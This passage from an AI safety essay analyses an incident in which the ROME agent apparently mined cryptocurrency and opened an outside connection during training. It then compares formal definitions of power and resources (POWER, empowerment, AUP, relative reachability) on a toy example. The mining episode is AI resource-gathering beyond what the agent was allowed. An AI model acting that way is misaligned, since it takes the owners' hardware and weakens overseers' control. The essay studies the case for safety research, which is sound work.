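If mining is unrelated to success, $p$ equals $b$ and training neither encourages nor discourages mining on average. If mining slows the agent down, training discourages it. Training encourages mining only if it tends to occur in episodes that succeed for some other reason, perhaps because an agent that explores its system thoroughly both solves more tasks and finds idle processors. If the agent succeeds in 60% of all episodes and 70% of those with mining, the average push toward mining is 0.1, even though mining doesn't contribute to the success. ROME's own algorithm assigns credit to chunks of an interaction, so the details differ, but a useless step could still be reinforced if it shares a chunk with useful ones.

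Reward can strengthen mining only after the agent has tried it, and the idea most likely comes from text. ROME's developers trained it on about a million code repositories, terminal sessions collected from developer forums, and recordings of other models at work. People who break into servers often use them to mine, which is presumably why the team suspected an intruder. A model that has learned what tends to happen on machines with powerful processors might sometimes start mining by imitation, without any purpose for the coins, and reward could then maintain the behaviour.

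Another possibility is that the agent started the mining unintentionally, by installing a package that contained a hidden mining program. The training tasks came from public repositories, and some public software contains such programs. This may explain some of the alerts, but the developers say the agent itself set up the outside connection, which counts against it as a full explanation.

Imitation, perhaps with some help from reward, seems the most likely explanation of the mining, but the published evidence can't establish it. The most useful comparison would be to give the same tasks to the model from before reinforcement learning. If it mined about as often, reward didn't create the behaviour. Researchers could then add a program that turns extra processing power into faster test results, which would give the agent a use for more hardware. An agent that was gathering compute as a means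 would then take more hardware, while one that was imitating intruders would mine as often as before. It would also help to know whether the agent ever tried to spend the coins.

The developers responded by building training tasks with similar opportunities to misbehave, along with examples of agents that completed them safely. Better examples may be enough if ROME was imitating what it had read. But if it was looking for useful means, it might learn to avoid mining and still find other means that the examples didn't cover.

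### Separating a means from an end

A direct test of resource-gathering would give an agent a goal unrelated to money, let it earn some, and vary how useful the money would be. None of these cases does all three. Suppose an agent has to send 100 parcels, postage is $3 each, and the score is the number of parcels that arrive by Friday. The agent can take on paid jobs, but each job takes an hour that it could spend packing. Its instructions don't mention profit.

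| Starting money | Postage | If money is a means to sending parcels | If money is an end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | $3 | Earns about $100, then stops | Keeps earning |
| $500 | $3 | Earns nothing | Keeps earning |
| $200 | Free | Earns nothing | Keeps earning |

The jobs have to take up time, because an agent with no better use for its time might keep earning just in case, as Bostrom's paperclip counter keeps counting. The agent also needs to be certain of the price of postage. If it thought the price might double, it would have a good reason to keep a reserve, which an observer could mistake for greed.

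A model might also keep earning because its instructions sound like the beginning of a story about a business, and it is imitating such stories. Researchers could test this by describing the same choice without prices or customers, and replacing dollars with credits the model has never come across. A model that had worked out what the credits were for would still earn the right number of them, while one that was imitating business stories would have few familiar cues to follow.

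Finally, an agent might want money for some purpose beyond the parcels. In the table it would look just like an agent that wanted money for its own sake, since both would keep earning after the postage was paid. But if the credits expired on Friday and could be spent only on postage, the agent with other plans for the money should lose interest in earning more than it needs for postage. The argument about instrumental convergence is mainly about this kind of agent.

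## One choice judged by every definition

The parcel experiment could separate means from ends, but it assumes that money is the resource. When a choice involves no money, we need a definition of "resource" to determine which option provides more resources, and the definitions give different answers even in a very simple case.

In room X, an agent can bring about outcome A or outcome B for certain. In room Y, it picks one of eight other outcomes, Y1 to Y8, and gets it with probability 0.4. Otherwise nothing happens, which counts as the eleventh outcome. All eleven are different, and each is permanent. The agent starts in one room and has one chance to move to the other. If it does nothing, it stays. Either way, it then picks an outcome.

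### Which room gives more control?

To calculate POWER, we give each outcome an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. In X the agent gets the better of two draws. In Y it gets the best of eight draws 40% of the time, and a single draw, the reward for nothing happening, the other 60%:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(X)=\tfrac{2}{3}\approx 0.667, \qquad \mathrm{POWER}(Y)=0.4\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}+0.6\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 0.656$$

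The discount factor cancels out, because the outcome arrives at the next step and lasts forever. X has slightly more POWER.

Y has the higher empowerment. A choice between two certain outcomes carries 1 bit. A choice among eight outcomes carries 3 bits when it succeeds and none when nothing happens, so with a 0.4 chance of success it carries 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 bits.

Both measures rise with the number of options and fall when the options are unreliable, but they weight the two differently. A choice among eight gives three times as many bits as a choice between two. It adds only 2.3 times as much reward, because it raises the average from 0.5 to 0.889, while a choice between two raises it to 0.667. Y therefore has more empowerment when its success rate is above 1/3 (about 0.33) but more POWER only when the rate is above 3/7 (about 0.43), so the measures disagree between those rates.

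| Success rate in Y | POWER of Y (X has 0.667) | Empowerment of Y (X has 1 bit) | Share of goals better served by Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.617 | 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.40 | 0.656 | 1.20 | 46% |
| 0.45 | 0.675 | 1.35 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0.694 | 1.50 | 51% |

The last column gives the share of random reward functions for which an agent would rather be in Y. At a success rate of 0.45, Y has more POWER, but the agent would rather be in X for most reward functions. When it prefers Y, it gains more from being there, on average, than it loses from being there when it prefers X. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER is a mean over reward functions, while the chance that an option is best behaves more like a median.

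POWER also depends on the value the modeller assumes for the eleventh outcome, "nothing happens". The calculation gives it the same average value as every other outcome. If it were always worth 0, Y's POWER would fall to 0.36, and Y would need a 75% success rate to match X.

Empowerment depends on an equivalent assumption about what the agent can observe. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this assumption in the definition, as a sensor that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. If the sensor could only sort Y's eight outcomes into two groups of four, Y's empowerment would be 0.4 bits. Y has more empowerment than X only if the agent can tell at least six of Y's outcomes apart.

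The way the agent enters its choice also matters. If it had to pick an outcome in Y by pressing three yes-or-no buttons in turn, its empowerment would be zero when measured one step ahead and 1.2 bits when measured three steps ahead. Turner and colleagues raised a similar objection when they developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), arguing that empowerment is too sensitive to how the modeller encodes actions.

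### Chances of getting what one wants

A third measure, which Heitzig and Potham proposed for human power, lies between these two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares it with empowerment. The measure starts from a list of possible goals and the probability that a person would attain each one if they pursued it. It raises each probability to a power $\zeta$, adds the results and takes a logarithm.

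If the goals are the ten outcomes an agent can aim for, then with $\zeta = 1$ the sum is 2 for X and 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 for Y. With $\zeta = 2$, it is still 2 for X but falls to 8 × 0.16 = 1.28 for Y. The ranking reverses at about $\zeta = 1.5$. Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be above 1, so that reliable success counts for more than the same total chance spread over many goals, but either room can still rank higher under this requirement.

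The two rooms might be an unusual case, so it helps to know how often such measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which an agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes. For every state they calculated three quantities:

- its empowerment
- its goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the agent's goal from what happens
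- a score that rises with the agent's chances of attaining its possible goals

The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments. For revelation and the attainment score, the figure was 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the best attainment score ranked above about 96% of states on revelation. The measures therefore agree fairly well in these environments, which favour agreement because every outcome is a possible goal. They are most likely to disagree about close competitors, such as X and Y.

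### Why no ranking of lotteries settles it

None of Tarsney's relations ranks the rooms. The rooms have no lottery in common, which rules out inclusion and interiority. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't make the rooms comparable, because X offers certainty and Y doesn't, while Y's lotteries cover nine outcomes and X's cover two.

X would rank higher if Y had only one option, because an agent in X could match a 40% chance by choosing A 40% of the time and B otherwise. Y would rank higher if its options always succeeded, but even at a success rate of 99%, neither room ranks above the other, although Y is better for 79% of random goals.

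The reason is the same as for the veto and the campaign budget. If agents are so hard to please that each wants exactly one of the eleven outcomes, those that want A or B choose X and the other 9 in 11 choose Y.

If each agent is content with any outcome except one, those that want to avoid "nothing happens" choose X. The rest can be sure of a good outcome in either room, so they toss a coin. Overall, 6 in 11 agents choose X at any success rate below 100%.

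Tarsney also considers a measure that ranks all options. For each possible set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability with which the agent could achieve an outcome in that set. Averaged over the 2,048 sets here, this is 0.75 for X and 0.70 for Y. The result equals the POWER we would get by tossing a coin to decide whether each outcome is worth 1 or 0. The answer is clear, but the measure no longer predicts what both populations would do.

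### The penalty for moving

An impact penalty compares the room the agent moves to with the one it would have stayed in. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to reach A and to reach Y1, with no discounting. Moving from X to Y lowers the agent's chance of reaching A from 1 to 0 and raises its chance of reaching Y1 from 0 to 0.4. Since AUP counts gains as well as losses, the changes add up to 1.4. Moving from Y to X reverses both changes, so the total is again 1.4.

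Turner and colleagues then divide the total by the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. That ability is 1 in X and 0.4 in Y, so the penalty becomes 1.4 for leaving X and 3.5 for leaving Y. If the auxiliary goals include all ten outcomes the agent can aim for, the total is 5.2 in each direction and the scaled penalties are 2.6 for leaving X and 1.6 for leaving Y, so leaving X now has the larger penalty.

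Relative reachability counts only losses. Without discounting, the reachability of an outcome is the highest probability with which the agent can bring it about. An agent that leaves X loses two outcomes it could have reached with certainty, so the average loss over all eleven outcomes is 2/11, or 0.18. An agent that leaves Y loses eight outcomes with a reachability of 0.4 and one with a reachability of 0.6, for an average of 3.8/11, or 0.35. The penalty for leaving Y is therefore about twice as large, although Y has less POWER.

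The difference comes entirely from the choice of goals. Calculating POWER for the population of agents that each want exactly one outcome would give 0.18 for X and 0.35 for Y, the same numbers as the penalties. Most of these agents get nothing from X, whereas an agent with uniform rewards usually finds either A or B fairly good.

Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties as cases of one formula:

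$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline, $x$ runs over the goals or states that matter, $V_x$ is how well the agent can do at each, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines how gains and losses count. AUP takes the absolute value of each difference, while relative reachability sets gains to zero. The loss of POWER fits the same formula if $f$ leaves each difference unchanged, so that gains count as negative.

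Gains for some goals can then cancel losses for others. Moving between the rooms changes POWER by only 0.011, but if AUP used many auxiliary goals with random uniform rewards, the average size of the change per goal would be about 0.24. The move makes a large difference to most goals, helping almost as many as it hurts. A penalty on changes in POWER would therefore let an agent exchange every outcome it could reach for a different set with almost no penalty.

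The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. Suppose the floor of X is a conveyor belt that will carry the agent into Y unless it holds on to the door. The inaction baseline is now Y, so relative reachability penalises the agent by 0.35 for staying in X and does not penalise it for letting the belt carry it to Y. If the baseline were the starting state, staying would incur no penalty and going to Y would incur 0.18. The belt does not change the agent's POWER or empowerment when it has to choose in either room.

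### What an agent would pay, and what coins add

How much an agent would pay to move depends on its goal. An agent in Y that values only A, at $100, would pay up to $100 to move to X. An agent in X that values only Y1, also at $100, would pay up to $40 to move to Y. For an agent that values A and Y1 at $100 each, being in X is worth $60 more than being in Y. All three agents are equally coherent.

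It does rule out paying $5 to go from X to Y and another $5 to come back, if the agent wants more money and gets nothing from the trip. But as *There are no coherence theorems* argues, an agent can avoid such losses without maximising expected utility.

Counting stocks can't compare the rooms, because neither contains any. If we put ten coins in X, then by this count X is ten coins richer, even if there is nothing to buy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one of the agent's optimal strategies includes collecting the coins if the agent doesn't care about the place where they lie and collecting them takes nothing that its best plan needs. This is true even of useless coins, since picking them up does no harm. They also prove that all its optimal strategies include collecting the coins only when the coins would pay for a better outcome.

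The definitions come closest to agreeing about a coin that helps. Suppose a coin in Y raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent may keep it unspent, as it would if its favourite outcome were "nothing happens". Y's POWER rises from 0.656 to 0.736 and its empowerment from 1.2 to 1.8 bits. The agent's new set of lotteries includes all the old ones, so a random agent is more likely than not to take the coin. An agent that values only Y1, at $100, would pay up to $20 for it. With Y1 as an auxiliary goal, AUP gives a penalty of 0.2, before scaling, for taking the coin if the agent would otherwise have lost the chance to take it. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.15 for losing the coin and none for taking it.

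When an agent in X settles on A, its POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.5 and its empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero, even if A is what it wanted. An agent has to give up options to get anything done, so losing them can't be a sign of waste in the way that losing money for nothing can.

### What someone has to supply

POWER needs a full probability distribution over goals. AUP needs a list of auxiliary goals, and relative reachability needs a list of states and a weight for each. Heitzig and Potham's measure needs a list of goals and the exponent $\zeta$, but no probabilities. Tarsney assumes only a few general properties of the distribution, but this leaves most options unranked. Empowerment needs no goals, but someone has to choose a sensor and a time horizon. Finding out what an agent would pay requires only that agent's goal and some form of money it wants.

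Only the two penalties need a baseline in this sense. The other definitions describe the agent's position in each room separately, and we can compare the results afterwards.

None of the definitions automatically counts what other people have. Suppose X has space for only one occupant, and the agent moves in by pushing a person out into a corridor where nothing ever happens. The person's POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.5 and their empowerment from 1 bit to zero, but the agent's numbers are the same as if the room had been empty. Likewise, ten coins from someone's pocket add as much to the agent's stock as ten from the floor. To register the loss, we would have to calculate the measure for the other person as well.

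Even then, the choice of measure matters. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimised a person's empowerment became adversaries and agents that maximised it were helpful. But an assistant that maximised a person's empowerment would put them in Y, even if they wanted A. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives them control of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. Another lets them attain whichever goal they have. The person's empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and about 3.7 bits with the second, although only the second is helpful.

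### Measuring the rooms with a trained model

Stocks are the easiest to measure in a trained model, since we can read an agent's balance. For POWER, we could put a model in each room, give it many random lists of scores for the eleven outcomes, and average the scores it gets. The average would depend on the model's choices as well as the room. A model that picked at random would average 0.5 in both rooms, and one that picked well in X but at random in Y would make X look much richer relative to Y than it is.

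Empowerment is "notoriously expensive to compute", according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), so researchers usually approximate it. Song and colleagues did this for language-model agents from records of their behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a simpler lower bound, which needs only how often agents attain the goal they are pursuing, $p$, and how often what happens would satisfy a goal picked at random, $q$:

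$$p\,\big(\log_2 p-\log_2 q\big)+(1-p)\,\big(\log_2(1-p)-\log_2(1-q)\big)$$

Suppose we watch agents in Y pursue each of the eight outcomes equally often. They succeed 40% of the time, and a goal picked at random from the eight would match the outcome 5% of the time, so the bound is 0.80 bits. For agents pursuing A and B in X, the rates are 100% and 50%, and the bound is 1 bit. The bound is exact for X but well below the true 1.2 bits for Y, so comparing the bounds would wrongly rank X above Y. Calculating the bound also requires knowing which goal each agent was pursuing, which is often the hardest thing to find out about a trained model.

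The penalties raise a similar difficulty, because they require estimating how well the agent could pursue goals it hasn't been given. In SafeLife, a network learned to estimate this for one auxiliary goal. Applying Tarsney's relations would require knowing every lottery the agent could bring about, which seems infeasible in any realistic environment.

If the model has a limited budget of tokens that it prefers to keep, we can easily record how many it gives up to change rooms. But *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* allows that a powerful system might go in circles that are too hard for people to detect. If we saw no waste in the record, we could then conclude only that the system looks coherent to us.

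### The three arguments under each definition

The table applies these results to the three arguments about resources. "Trivial" means that the definition already assumes the conclusion.

| What counts as a resource | Capable agents will gather resources | A safe agent can leave resources alone | A rational agent doesn't waste resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stock, such as energy or coins | Goes through if taking it yields more than it uses up, a better plan needs it, and the agent cares little about where it comes from | Fails for anything that nobody has listed as a stock | Goes through if the stock runs down and the agent has a use for more |
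| POWER | Goes through for most goals in environments with the right symmetries, but not for every goal | Fails, because gains for some goals cancel losses for others | Fails, because an agent gives up POWER whenever it settles on what it wants |
| Empowerment | Fails, because extra influence may serve none of the agent's goals | Fails, because at a success rate of 1/3 an agent could swap rooms with no change in empowerment | Fails, because using an option isn't wasting it |
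| A wider set of lotteries | Goes through when one option includes all the other's lotteries, and is trivial if power just means getting what one wants | Fails, because an agent that had to keep every lottery could never choose anything | Trivial, because the definition assumes an expected-utility maximiser |
| The ability to pursue auxiliary goals | Fails, because the agent need not share those goals | Goes through for the agent's own abilities, given suitable goals, weights and a baseline, but not for other people's | Fails, because the penalty is the same whether or not the agent had a good reason to move |
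| Money as a yardstick | Trivial, because the argument assumes that the agent wants more money | Fails, because a price reveals what the agent wants and not what others lose | Goes through for agents that pay to go in circles, but doesn't show that they must maximise expected utility |
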